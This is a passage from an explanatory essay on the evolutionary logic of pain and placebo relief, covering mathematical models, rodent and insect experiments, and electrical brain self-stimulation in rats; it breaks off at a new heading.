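This would also explain why people can't relieve their own pain at will. Hope depends on belief, and people can't choose what they believe. They come to believe in a treatment because it worked before, they have reasons to expect it to work, or someone they trust recommends it. Trust in authority is the weak point in this system. A man who wants snake oil to cure his back pain has no past success or good argument to go on, but he can probably find a salesman who will recommend it. Humphrey regards relief from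 false hope as a biological mistake, since the man's pain may ease while his back gets worse. Any animal that can use true information about the future can also be misled by false information, but convincing fakes were probably rare in prehistory.

Starks (2026), in *It isn't magic—it's biology*, restates the theory more strongly, arguing that people can reliably obtain placebo relief only with an authority's permission. That goes too far, because mice have obtained placebo relief from a chamber where the floor used to be cooler, which shows that a cue can work without a doctor or anyone else giving permission.

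Humphrey's evidence is suggestive but indirect. Shlomo Breznitz had people hold a hand in ice-cold water for as long as they could bear it. Of those who knew the test would end after four minutes, 60% lasted the full time, compared with 30% of those who did not know. Humphrey suspects that the informed group felt less pain, but Breznitz did not report pain levels, and people may endure the same pain for longer when they know when it will end. In *The Evolved Self-Management System* (2011), Humphrey adds an experiment in which researchers infected hamsters under artificial lighting. With the same food and the same infection, hamsters kept on summer day lengths fought off the infection completely, while those on winter day lengths only held it in check.

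### A model of how much effort to spend

Trimmer, Marshall and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the placebo effect from an evolutionary perspective*, turned Humphrey's argument into simple mathematical models. In one of them, an animal is ill in an environment of quality *a*, which is higher when food is plentiful and predators are few. The animal chooses how much effort, *u*, to put into fighting the disease, from 0 to 1. More effort lowers its risk of dying from the disease, but leaves less energy for avoiding starvation and predators:

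risk from disease = (1 − u)² / 10

risk from everything else = (1 + u) / (20a)

The best effort is the one that makes the total risk smallest. At that point, a little more effort reduces the first risk by exactly as much as it increases the second, so (1 − u)/5 = 1/(20a), which gives:

u = 1 − 1/(4a)

The best level of effort is about 0.38 in a poor environment, where *a* is 0.4, and about 0.69 in a good one, where *a* is 0.8. An animal in a poor environment therefore holds back some of its capacity to recover, and should use more of it when a cue indicates that conditions have improved.

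By the same formulas, an animal in the poor environment that responds to a false cue by raising its effort to 0.69 increases its total risk of death from 21.1% to 22.1%. An animal in the good environment that ignores a true cue and stays at 0.38 has a risk of 12.5% instead of 11.5%. Each mistake adds one percentage point to the risk, so an animal choosing between these two levels of effort should follow any cue that is right more than half the time. Selection can therefore favour responding to cues even if some of them are false. In University of Bristol's *New insights into placebo effect*, Trimmer accepts that waiting for a useless pill is not the best policy, but says that "the general responsiveness to cues is adaptive".

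The models also imply that some placebos should do harm, because believing that a treatment will fight the disease can reduce the immune response. Suppose a patient in the good environment believes that a pill halves the risk from disease at every level of immune effort. The best level of effort would then fall from 0.69 to 0.38. If the pill is inert, the patient's true risk rises from 11.5% to 12.5%. A patient who believes instead that conditions have become safer should put in more immune effort and may recover faster, so two patients with equal faith in the same pill could fare differently. Testing this on sick people would be hard to justify, since it would require persuading them that a dummy pill will cure them.

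This version of the model explains why an animal would hold back energy, but pain relief uses hardly any energy. The model omits the harm of leaving a wound unguarded, which it has to include to explain why relief waits for a cue.

### The price of an unguarded wound

In an example with invented numbers, an animal's life is worth 100, and ignoring a wound reduces that value by 10. Guarding the wound reduces it by 1 when the animal is safe. Under attack, guarding lowers the animal's chance of escape from 0.9 to 0.6.

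| | Guards the wound | Suppresses the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81 |
| Safe | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

Suppressing pain gains the animal 21 under attack and loses it 9 when it is safe. Now suppose that a fraction *p* of injuries happen under attack. An animal with access to its own pain relief uses it in all of these cases, but also misuses it in a fraction *m* of the safe ones. Compared with an animal that can never suppress pain, its average gain per injury is:

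21p − 9(1 − p)m

This is positive only if:

m < 21p / [9(1 − p)]

If 5% of injuries happen under attack, an animal that suppressed its pain in more than about 12% of safe cases (1.05 / 8.55) would do worse than one with no access. If it suppressed its pain after every injury, it would lose 7.5 per injury. An animal that learns quickly from the relief and slowly, if at all, from an infection several days later would probably do roughly that.

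Giving relief only when a cue is present can keep misuse below the limit. Suppose the cue is present in 90% of attacks and 2% of safe injuries. The average gain is then 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.02 × 8.55, or about 0.77. The animal misses some escapes but keeps nearly three-quarters of the maximum benefit of 1.05.

The limit depends heavily on how bad the wound is. Changing only the cost of ignoring it gives:

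| Cost of ignoring the wound | Gain under attack | Loss when safe | Highest tolerable misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.5 | 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 21 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 12 | 19 | 3% |

The limits on an animal's control over its own pain could therefore be fairly loose for a scratch, but would need to be much tighter for a broken leg. The example leaves out what an animal fails to learn when it feels less pain, and including this would lower the limits further.

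The example also reveals a difficulty in Humphrey's account. Humphrey expects safety, good company and regular meals to reduce the value of pain, but here safety is a reason to keep the pain, because the animal is now free to guard its wound. Relief makes sense for a safe animal only if the cue also indicates that guarding is unnecessary. If treatment reduced the harm from ignoring the wound from 10 to 0.5, suppressing the pain would yield 99.5, slightly more than the 99 from guarding. A useful cue for relief therefore has to indicate either that guarding is too dangerous or that the wound no longer needs it, and general comfort indicates neither.

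### Why the default is pain

Guarding a wound that would have healed anyway is a false alarm. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that evolution should produce many false alarms, because they usually do much less harm than a missed danger. In *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), he proposes that, if a defence protects completely, an animal should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds the harm from responding divided by the harm from not responding when the danger is real.

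If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, an animal does best to flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For noises right at this threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary, but the animal is still following the best policy. With louder or more lion-like noises, a smaller share of flights would be false alarms.

Under Nesse's rule, an animal should feel pain from the wound even without proof that the pain is needed. An animal loses 1 by guarding the wound but avoids a loss of 10, so a safe animal should keep guarding as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the wound needs it. Relief should wait until the animal is at least 90% sure the wound doesn't need guarding. Suppressing pain to escape gains 21 if there is an attack and loses 9 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds 9/30, or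 30%. With these numbers, a likely predator should bring relief more readily than a vague reassurance.

The principle also helps explain why doctors can often block pain or fever safely, since many of these responses are stronger than the situation requires. Nesse warns that the rare exceptions can be severe, as when a patient develops pneumonia after surgery because drugs have suppressed coughing too much. But the principle can justify almost any amount of pain if a theorist chooses afterwards how much harm to assign to feeling pain and to going without it, so a real test has to measure those harms beforehand.

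### Estimating whether a wound has healed

Both thresholds depend on a probability that the animal must estimate from incomplete evidence. Seymour, Crook and Chen, in *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, treat this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to keep a system on course. In their account, the brain cannot observe the state of the injury directly, so it infers it from nociceptors, touch, immune signals, the sight of blood, the way a joint moves and the animal's prior beliefs.

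The brain then uses this estimate to adjust behaviour and pain. When injury seems likely, the animal should explore less, care less about ordinary rewards and avoid threats more readily. As in Bolles and Fanselow's model, pain is relieved during an attack and the animal protects the wound afterwards. Seymour and colleagues add an estimate of the injury that the brain keeps revising as new evidence arrives.

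That estimate is hard to keep accurate, because the brain's own actions alter the evidence. An animal has to move an injured limb, and risk some pain, to learn whether moving it still hurts. Changing the strength of the pain signal creates a similar problem. Suppose a wound would produce a signal of 80, but the brain has cut it to 40. Unless the brain accounts for this reduction, it may estimate that the wound has half healed.

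Engineers and neuroscientists call an internal record of a command an efference copy. With an accurate copy, the brain could work out that the original signal was 80. But Seymour and colleagues point out that the brain doesn't directly control some of the processes that amplify pain, and that any adjustment can add noise. Each change to the signal therefore makes the injury harder for the brain to estimate, even with an accurate copy, which is another reason to limit access to relief.

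Mistakes about healing also differ in how much harm they do. An animal that wrongly assumes it has recovered may reopen the wound, while one that wrongly assumes it is still injured loses time for feeding or mating. Seymour and colleagues think that humans usually do better to assume the injury persists, because they can often rest while others help them. A solitary animal with high energy needs can't rest for as long.

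Company may therefore reduce pain by signalling that help is available, as Humphrey expects, or increase it by making rest safer and so raising the value of guarding a wound. Williams reviews evidence for both effects. A mouse in pain shows more pain-related behaviour beside a littermate than beside a stranger, yet a female that stays close to a mouse in pain appears to reduce its pain. In people, a trusted person's touch reduces pain induced in experiments. Some of these differences may reflect how openly an animal shows pain rather than how much it feels.

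### Pain as a costly bid

A control system can estimate an injury and act on it without feeling anything. Kolodny and colleagues accept this, and argue that stronger motivation isn't enough to explain why animals have feelings, because a designer could tie motivation directly to outcomes. They propose that pain helps when several systems within one brain compete for control of the body.

Suppose that guarding a leg is worth 9 to an animal and feeding is worth 4. A separate system bids for each activity, and the highest bid controls what the animal does. If bidding carries no penalty, both systems do best by bidding as high as possible, so the bids contain no information. If each system incurs a penalty equal to its bid, the feeding system loses by bidding more than 4, and the guarding system can win with 5. The proposal is that pain reflects the penalties that keep systems from inflating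 their bids. Without a penalty for ignoring an injury, the guarding system would lose to any system that inflated its bid.

Unrestricted access to relief would defeat this arrangement, because a system that could cancel its own penalties could again bid without limit. The strength of pain would have to depend on something the competing systems don't control.

A fairly serious objection is that biologists usually invoke costly signals when individuals have conflicting interests, as when a male tries to impress a female. Parts of one brain succeed or fail together, so it is less clear why they would exaggerate. One possible answer is that they learn from different feedback, and a system that learns only from food might well overstate the value of eating. That seems plausible, but it needs evidence of competing bids in real brains. Even then, the costs might discourage exaggeration without anyone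 feeling them.

### Rival explanations

Relief could also depend on cues even if the brain has no regulator that weighs harms and benefits. This dependence might be a by-product of learning, because a brain that learns what usually follows a cue will sometimes expect relief where there is none. It might also be a by-product of attention, because an animal absorbed in a threat or a treatment has less attention left for its wound. These explanations make different predictions about the same cue in two situations.

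| Explanation | What should lower pain | The same cue, when ignoring the wound would cost more |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that weighs costs | Evidence that pain is not worth its cost | Less relief |
| By-product of learning | A cue that the brain associates with less pain | Equal relief |
| By-product of attention | Anything absorbing enough | Equal relief, unless the wound draws more attention |

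Learning explains much of placebo relief. Volunteers who had previously received morphine got some relief from salt water even when they thought it was an antibiotic, which is easier to explain by a learned association than by hope. *The "Health Governor"* describes another finding, that an injection relieves pain only half as much when the patient can't see it. This fits the regulator theory, but also any other theory in which expectation matters.

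Learning can't fully explain relief under threat, because rats became less sensitive to pain when they smelled a stressed rat, without any training. For placebos, the learning explanation overlaps with Humphrey's. Humphrey includes past experience among the main sources of hope, and accepts that responding to placebos may not be useful in itself. The main disagreement is over whether the brain's response also depends on the downsides of acting on what it has learned.

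The hamster experiment is the best evidence here that animals adjust to such demands. But a seasonal response to day length may be a fixed programme, and the experiment measured recovery from infection, not pain. It therefore doesn't show that a person's belief in a pill acts on the same mechanism.

Attention clearly affects pain. Howard Fields's theory, which Seymour describes as the motivation–decision model, can account for this. It proposes that the brain inhibits pain when escape or a large reward matters more. Attention may then be part of how the brain gives priority to one goal, rather than an alternative to weighing harms and benefits. Distraction alone explains the evidence less well. Shock relieved pain as much in anaesthetised rats as in waking ones, although the anaesthetised rats could hardly have been distracted. A placebo cream also relieves pain mainly where people apply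 it, even though it presumably draws their attention there.

Some evidence favours a more specific role for learning. Seymour reports that continuing pain falls when relief is uncertain but controllable, which is when a person has most to learn about how to obtain it. This fits the idea that the brain adjusts pain to make learning easier. Hope alone wouldn't explain the result, since a certain prospect of relief should give more hope than an uncertain one. The result doesn't rule out a regulator, but it suggests that the value of information is one of the factors that influence it.

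### The charge of storytelling

In Science-Based Medicine, the cancer surgeon David Gorski dismisses the health governor as speculation without good evidence that it exists. He cites two reviews of trials that compared placebos with no treatment. The 2001 review found no significant effect on objective outcomes, and possible small benefits for pain and some other outcomes that patients rated themselves. The 2010 review found effects mainly on pain and nausea, but these effects were hard to distinguish from biased reporting.

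These reviews count heavily against the broader version of Humphrey's theory. Humphrey claimed that placebos work almost wherever the body can cure itself, and cited a woman whose cancer disappeared after she took up dieting, exercise and positive thinking. A single recovery can't show that hope released her immune system. Gorski knows of no convincing trial in which a placebo lengthened the lives of cancer patients. The Trimmer model may still describe how animals ration immune effort, but there is little reason to think that a sugar pill changes that effort enough to cure a serious disease.

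The evidence supports the narrower claim about pain better, because drugs that block opioids can reduce placebo relief without changing what people believe about their treatment. The pattern in the trials also makes some sense given Humphrey's own reasoning about trade-offs. A brain can turn down a symptom with little energy and turn it up again if the wound gets worse, but it can't recover the energy and nutrients already used in an immune response. A cautious brain should therefore let weak cues influence pain more than healing. However, Humphrey did not make this prediction, so the trials don't confirm it.

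Overcoming Bias' *Placebos Show Care* argues that pills rarely worked well enough to be a credible sign that it was safe to spend energy on healing, and that the body should soon have noticed. It suggests that medicine instead reassures people by showing that somebody cares about them. If so, relief should depend more on the carer than on how well the treatment has worked before. Care may well contribute, but it can't explain placebo relief in mice whose only learned cue was the temperature of a floor.

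Humphrey could count care as one more sign of safety. This flexibility is the strongest reason for Gorski's complaint, because a theory in which every comforting event counts as a cue can explain any result. To avoid this problem, an experimenter could train two groups of animals to expect relief from one cue, check that both had learned it equally well, and then present it when one group had minor wounds and the other had wounds that would be dangerous to ignore. If both groups got the same relief, the case for a regulator that weighs the possible harm of relief would be much weaker.

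## Which needs may turn pain down: feeding, hunger, thirst and fear, 2005 to 2025

Eating can weaken an animal's response to pain even when the animal is not wounded, frightened or expecting relief. Hayley Foo and Peggy Mason, neurobiologists at the University of Chicago, showed this by applying annoying but harmless heat to one hind paw of rats. According to UChicago Medicine's *Brainstem blocks pain to protect key behaviors* (2005), rats normally pulled the paw away within seconds, but rats that were eating delayed this for six to eight seconds and kept eating. Earlier studies had found that food-deprived animals put eating ahead of responding to pain, but these rats were well fed.

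Foo and Mason then recorded from the RVM. While a rat held and chewed its food, the ON-cells, which strengthen pain signals, went quiet, and the OFF-cells, which weaken them, fired. Drinking and urinating had a similar effect. When the experimenters inactivated the region with drugs, the delay disappeared, so the rats weren't just too busy to move. A strong puff of air, which may resemble an approaching predator, also cancelled the effect when it came just before the meal: the ON-cells became active and the rats responded to the heat again.

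UChicago Medicine's *Comfort food* (2009) describes a second set of experiments, in which Foo and Mason put water or sugar water directly into rats' mouths, so the rats did not have to want a drink to get one. Plain water delayed withdrawal as much as a chocolate chip did, and saccharin, which has no calories, also delayed it. Bitter quinine had no effect. When a drug had made the rats ill, chocolate no longer delayed withdrawal, but water still did.

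Pain relief during a meal therefore depends on whether the rat's brain treats what it is swallowing as good, and the same chocolate may or may not relieve pain depending on the rat's health. This judgment is crude, since saccharin also brings relief. But it probably doesn't need to be strict, because the relief ends with the mouthful and a burn has little time to get worse.

### Pain as one claim among several

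Howard Fields, who was not involved in these experiments, saw them as evidence about how a brain chooses between conflicting goals. "OFF cells help you feed instead of flee," he told UChicago Medicine. In his motivation–decision model, the brain weighs responding to pain against the animal's other options, using the injury signal, bodily states such as hunger, and cues that predict reward or danger. OFF-cells weaken the pain signal when eating takes priority, and ON-cells strengthen it when responding to the pain does.

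Suppose a mouthful of food is worth 5 to a rat, and moving its paw away from mild heat is worth 2. Eating is worth more, so the OFF-cells fire. If a puff of air suggests a predator, the need to stay alert to anything touching the body might add 6 to the value of responding. Responding is then worth 8, more than eating, so the ON-cells fire instead.

The withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord, so a choice to finish the mouthful has to take effect there. If the brain only ignored the pain signal, the reflex could still interrupt the meal.

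The results fit the model only loosely. If the brain compared values, better food should bring more pain relief, yet rats delayed reacting to pain as long for standard chow as for chocolate chips, yogurt drops or butter cookies. Mason concluded that the effect is "not about hunger or appetite". The model could still hold if the comparison determines only which goal takes priority, and the amount of relief doesn't depend on how much more that goal is valued. That would explain the similar delays, but it would make the model harder to test, because behaviour would change only when a different goal took priority.

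The word "decision" can also mislead, because the brainstem can evidently relieve pain in response to sugar by itself, at least in young rats. *A brainstem substrate for analgesia elicited by intraoral sucrose* reports that sugar still relieved pain in ten-day-old rats after experimenters had cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem, and that the relief even increased. Chen and Heinricher note, however, that nobody has traced the route by which signals about feeding reach the RVM. They also cite a report that a sweet drink did not relieve pain in adult humans, although sugar seems to help infants. The rat results may therefore not apply to adult humans.

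### Hunger spares the new pain

In 2018 Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported that hunger weakened mice's responses to inflammatory pain, the lasting pain of swollen and damaged tissue. Judging by their behaviour, hungry mice also found this pain less aversive. Hunger did not change their responses to acute painful stimuli.

The effect came from AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal lacks food. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* (Dickinson, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which activating these cells made well-fed mice eat as if they were starving. Alhadeff's group found that activating them also abolished responses to inflammatory pain. AgRP neurons send fibres to at least 14 brain regions, and each neuron seems to connect mostly to one of them, so the group could test the connections separately. The connection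 to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for pain signals going to the forebrain, suppressed inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or a painkiller. The chemical messenger was neuropeptide Y (NPY), acting on the Y1 receptor.

Lasting and acute pain make an animal do different things, which helps explain why hunger spares acute pain. Lasting pain makes a mouse rest and guard its wound. A well-fed mouse loses little by resting, but each hour of rest brings a starving mouse closer to death, so the pain becomes less useful as hunger rises. Acute pain makes a mouse lift its foot off something sharp or hot, which hardly delays the search for food, so it is useful however hungry the mouse is. A hungry mouse also has to explore, and it would probably collect more injuries if it stopped noticing new ones. It can still learn where danger is from a new injury, whereas it has already learned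 most of what it can from an older wound.

The same reasoning explains why eating does suppress acute pain. A rat holding food in its paws may drop it if it jumps away, so even a quick withdrawal interferes with eating. In both cases, the brain seems to suppress the particular response that interferes with what the animal needs.

In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing* (2014), Wright, Li and colleagues gave 14 human volunteers painful laser pulses in two sessions, one after an overnight fast and one after a large breakfast. The volunteers initially rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but the difference was temporary. The mouse results suggest that hunger should not affect pain as brief as this. The sample was small, and people in a laboratory know that the laser is unlikely to injure them, but the result is a reason not to assume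 that hunger always leaves acute pain unchanged.

Pain can also suppress feeding through the parabrachial nucleus, the same nucleus in which hunger suppresses pain, as one would expect if the two compete. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, studied other mouse parabrachial neurons, which respond to noxious stimuli and send fibres to the hypothalamus. Activating them made mice eat less often and work less hard for food.

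### Where hunger, thirst and fear meet

Nitsan Goldstein, then a student in Betley's laboratory, found that thirst and fear also reduce lasting pain. Goldstein, Betley and colleagues, including Bradley Taylor's group at the University of Pittsburgh, published the mechanism in *Nature* in 2025. They used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, to watch parabrachial cells with the Y1 receptor. Penn Today reports that these cells responded briefly to acute pain but fired steadily during lasting pain, even after outward signs of pain had faded. When hunger or fear is more urgent, other neurons release NPY, which reduces the Y1 cells' activity.

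*Nature's Own 'Off Switch' for Chronic Pain* (Vitone, 2025) describes some of the tests. The experimenters frightened the mice with the scent of a fox, a predator, rather than with a painful shock. Taylor's group worked with mice whose injured nerves made them overreact to a light touch or a drop of cool liquid on the skin. These mice stopped overreacting, although their nerves were still damaged.

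The steady firing suggests how one circuit can reduce lasting pain and leave acute pain mostly intact. If a need removes the constant background activity, a sudden burst could still stand out. To use made-up figures, if the background is 20 and a burst adds 60, the peak is 80. Removing the background lowers the peak to 60, so the lasting pain is gone but the acute pain signal has fallen by only a quarter. This is only one possibility, because NPY may not work by simple subtraction and other cells also carry acute pain.

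Separate cells for lasting pain could also produce the same result, and there is evidence of some specialisation in a different parabrachial population. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* reports that these neurons hardly respond to heat in healthy mice but respond strongly after inflammation or nerve injury. The Y1 neurons are less neatly organised and are scattered among many other cell types. Betley suspects that this scattering lets the brain dampen several kinds of painful input at once.

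Pain relief through hunger, thirst or fear is an example of controlled access, because an animal would find it hard to misuse. A mouse with a sore leg could keep its pain down by refusing to eat, but starvation would harm it far more than the relief helped, and the relief should fade once it ate. Fear is easier to produce, since a scent is enough, but a mouse cannot frighten itself whenever its leg hurts.

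### A simulated body that rests less when hungry

If hunger makes an injured animal rest less, its wounds should heal less well. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) explores this in a simple simulated body with an energy store, tissue that can be injured, and receptors that detect the damage. Activity brings in food but also strains the injury, and repairing tissue uses energy.

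The receptors affect how active each part of the body is through a multiplier, or gain:

log(gain) = a × local receptor signal + (b + c × hunger) × total receptor signal

Here a controls how much the body guards the injured part, and b controls how much the whole body rests. A negative b reduces an injured body's activity, and a positive c weakens this effect when the body is hungry. Suppose b is −0.5, c is 0.8 and the total receptor signal is 1. Leaving out the local part, activity without hunger falls to e^−0.5, or 61% of normal. If hunger is 0.3, the exponent becomes −0.26 and activity falls only to 77%.

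Balduzzi used a learning procedure to adjust these numbers to maintain the body's energy and tissue, with food plentiful in some episodes and scarce in others. In all ten simulated bodies, the learned value of c was positive, so hunger reduced rest and suppressed the pain that came through the receptors.

But the total hurt barely changed. Balduzzi defines feeling bad as the rate at which a body's internal signals push it towards the point where it can no longer respond to anything, which is roughly death. These include signals about energy as well as injury. In a hungry body, the receptors contributed less hurt, but the energy signals contributed more because repairing the wound drained an energy store that was already low. The hungry body also lost more tissue. When hunger did not affect the gain, the total hurt rose with hunger.

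In a variation without the hunger link, the learning procedure maximised the body's responsiveness, with the gain included in the score, so adjusting the gain could inflate the score. It learned to raise activity everywhere after an injury. The injury felt good at first, but then the energy store collapsed and the tissue was lost. Balduzzi calls this body a wirehead. The original procedure had access to the same gain but adjusted it to preserve the body.

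The simulation shows that a link from hunger to the gain can help a body survive scarcity, but not that natural selection would create one, because Balduzzi built in the link and only its sign and size were learned. "Hurt" is also a quantity defined by Balduzzi's theory, and someone who rejects the theory has no reason to think that the total stays the same in a real animal. The model also doesn't explain the most distinctive mouse result, because it applies the same gain to a new injury and to lingering inflammation. The prediction about tissue is easier to test. Experimenters could block the Y1 receptors in the parabrachial nucleus of some hungry, injured mice and see whether those mice rest more and heal better than the others.

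### Stressed fish

Feeding weakens responses to noxious stimuli in many animals. *Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila* (Nakamizo-Dojo, Ishii and colleagues, 2023) cites examples in cats, chickens, leeches, crayfish and molluscs. Either a common ancestor of these animals already had such control, or several lineages evolved it separately because they faced the same conflict. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing the mechanisms, because both could produce similar behaviour.

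Among vertebrates, the case for shared ancestry is fairly good. Wolkers, Barbosa and colleagues (2013), in *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone*, studied piauçu, a South American freshwater fish that normally swims fast and erratically after an injection of dilute formaldehyde under the skin. Before the injection, they pressed some fish against the side of the tank with a metal screen for three or five minutes, which raised the stress hormone cortisol from about 9 to more than 115 nanograms per millilitre. In these fish, formaldehyde caused no more swimming than harmless salt water did. Restraint alone did not change how much fish swam, so exhaustion doesn't explain the result. The effect was still present five minutes after the restraint but was gone by ten.

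Naloxone blocked the pain relief from three minutes of restraint but not from five. Rats showed much the same pattern when a longer shock changed their pain relief from the opioid to the non-opioid kind. Wolkers and colleagues also cite evidence that a chemical alarm signal from other piauçu produces relief that naloxone blocks, as the smell of a stressed rat does in other rats. Fish have opioid receptors similar to those of mammals. Fish and mammals are unlikely to have separately evolved relief with the same triggers, the same chemistry and a similar switch as stress continues, so their common ancestor, more than 400 million years ago, probably had some form of it. But each group had only about eight fish and the dose of naloxone was large, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the details of the switch.

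### Sugar and the fruit-fly larva

Insects don't have genes for opioids or opioid receptors, so any control they have over nociception must work differently. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022), in *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, argue that insect brains probably do have such control. Hungry fruit flies are less likely to jump away from noxious heat, but hunger has no such effect on decapitated flies, which still respond to the heat. Bumblebees tolerate a noxious stimulus to reach sugar solution, but how readily depends on whether a stronger solution is available elsewhere. This looks much like the comparison in Fields's model. After a jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the suboesophageal ganglion, a part of the brain, the cockroach needs a stronger stimulus before it tries to escape.

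A year later, Nakamizo-Dojo and colleagues found a pathway of this kind in fruit-fly larvae. They identified six neurons that run from the larva's brain to the endings of its nociceptors and reduce their output by releasing GABA. A larva that touches something very hot rolls sideways like a corkscrew. When the researchers silenced the six neurons, 81% of larvae rolled after a hard poke, compared with 52% to 56% of ordinary larvae. When they activated the neurons with light, 24% rolled.

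Feeding engages this pathway, but hunger does not. Fed larvae took a median of 2.2 seconds to roll away from heat, and starved larvae took 2.1 seconds. Starved larvae that had just eaten sugar took 8.1 seconds. They crawled at normal speed, so the sugar had not made them sluggish. The researchers then compared different sugars:

| What starved larvae ate | Median time before rolling |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 s |
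| Sucrose | 5.2 s |
| D-glucose | 4.8 s |
| D-fructose | 3.9 s |
| L-glucose | 1.8 s |
| Arabinose | 2.0 s |

L-glucose and arabinose taste sweet to flies but do not nourish them. Nourishing sugars activate glucose-sensing neurons in the brain, which trigger the release of insulin, and insulin activates the six descending neurons. Blocking any of these steps removed the effect. A larva therefore can't get relief from sweetness alone, whereas saccharin was enough for Foo and Mason's rats.

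In the stricter test, pain relief appears only 30 to 60 minutes after the larva starts eating again, and only if it has starved for several hours beforehand. That is too late to protect the first mouthfuls, whereas in rats pain relief does protect them. Nakamizo-Dojo and colleagues think the relief puts feeding ahead of escape, which makes sense if a starved larva has found good food and should stay with it despite some danger. But a larva that has been eating for an hour is less desperate, so it might have more reason to leave. The experiments show much more clearly how sugar weakens the escape response than why it does.

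### Inherited parts, separate circuits

According to Walters (2018), *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, molluscs, arthropods and the group that includes humans last shared an ancestor about 550 million years ago. Predators have injured animals in all three groups ever since, so similar defences could easily have evolved more than once. Walters reports that molluscs and arthropods can suppress nociceptive responses, but that it is uncertain whether opioids are involved.

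Some of the chemistry may be inherited from a common ancestor. Insects have a relative of NPY called neuropeptide F, which suppresses escape responses in fruit-fly larvae, much as NPY suppresses lasting pain in hungry mice. But it doesn't seem to have this effect in honeybees. GABA is even weaker evidence of a common origin, because nervous systems use it for so many kinds of inhibition that two lineages could have started using it for this one independently. Insects and vertebrates most likely inherited many of the same parts and evolved different circuits from them.

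If so, the insect evidence is more useful for explaining why such control exists. Weakening escape responses during or after feeding is more likely to have helped animals survive if distant lineages evolved ways to do it separately. A trait inherited from one ancestor might have spread by accident and persisted.

None of this shows that a fly larva feels less pain after a meal, or that it feels pain at all. The six neurons act where nociceptors pass on their signals, before the information reaches the brain, and the experimenters measured rolling. Gibbons and colleagues argue that control from the brain makes felt pain in insects at least plausible, since researchers accept a reduced response as a sign of reduced pain in mice. But a machine without feelings would also need a way to stop one response from interrupting another. Gibbons and colleagues also cite experiments in which people reported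 less pain without any change in their reflexes, and others in which only the reflexes changed.

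## How reward is tied to bodily need, from the self-stimulation experiments of 1954 onward

Hungry animals put up with some pain to eat, and food is more rewarding to them than to animals that have just eaten. The brain therefore adjusts both pain and reward to the state of the body. The value of adjusting reward is clearest in experiments that bypassed the adjustment by giving rats a reward unconnected to anything they needed.

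The psychologist James Olds was sending brief electric currents into the brain of a rat as it wandered around an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that the current worked as a reward.

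In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. If a pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each later hour. If the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rat pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and at some sites up to 7,000 times. Rats also learned a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took more than 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they were not just repeating a movement compulsively.

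These results contradicted a leading theory of the time, which held that reward is only a fall in stimulation, such as the easing of hunger, because the rats found an increase in stimulation rewarding. Well-fed rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured stronger shocks to get to it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get to a meal.

### When rats neglect food

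Whether a rat gives up food for the current depends on where the electrode is placed. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats a choice between two levers in daily half-hour sessions. One lever delivered current, and the other delivered food when the rats were hungry or water when they were thirsty. Eight rats almost ignored both the food and the water, while the other eight ate and drank steadily.

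All eight rats that deprived themselves of food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the hypothalamus, or in a midbrain region where its fibres converge. None of the other rats had electrodes in the bundle. But the rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for current before food was available, so the strength of the reward may matter more than the location of the electrode.

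Electrical brain stimulation did not remove the rats' hunger. Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat pressed a lever for stimulation, then replayed the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as often as usual. They had neglected both only when getting them meant leaving the stimulation lever.

*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that rats stimulated continuously in the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks lost weight only temporarily, and presents this as a refutation of the idea that such stimulation makes rats starve. But these rats did not have to give up anything to get the current, so the result agrees with Rossi and Stutz's playback test and doesn't show that a rat with a lever would eat enough.

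The lever experiments also made starvation more likely, because the half-hour session was a rat's only chance to eat or drink that day. Stimulation at some sites became less rewarding with use. Olds describes a rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only about 1,000 times when given a full day. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

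Rats don't always choose the strongest current available. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* illustrates an experiment in which two levers both delivered current, but one made the next dose slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Two rats switched between the levers for hours and kept the current within a narrow range. A stronger current spreads further and can reach sites where stimulation is unpleasant, so the rats may not have been showing restraint.

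Unrestricted access to a reward therefore harms a rat mainly when the rat chooses it over everything else and the reward, unlike most natural rewards, doesn't weaken with use.

### How the body limits reward

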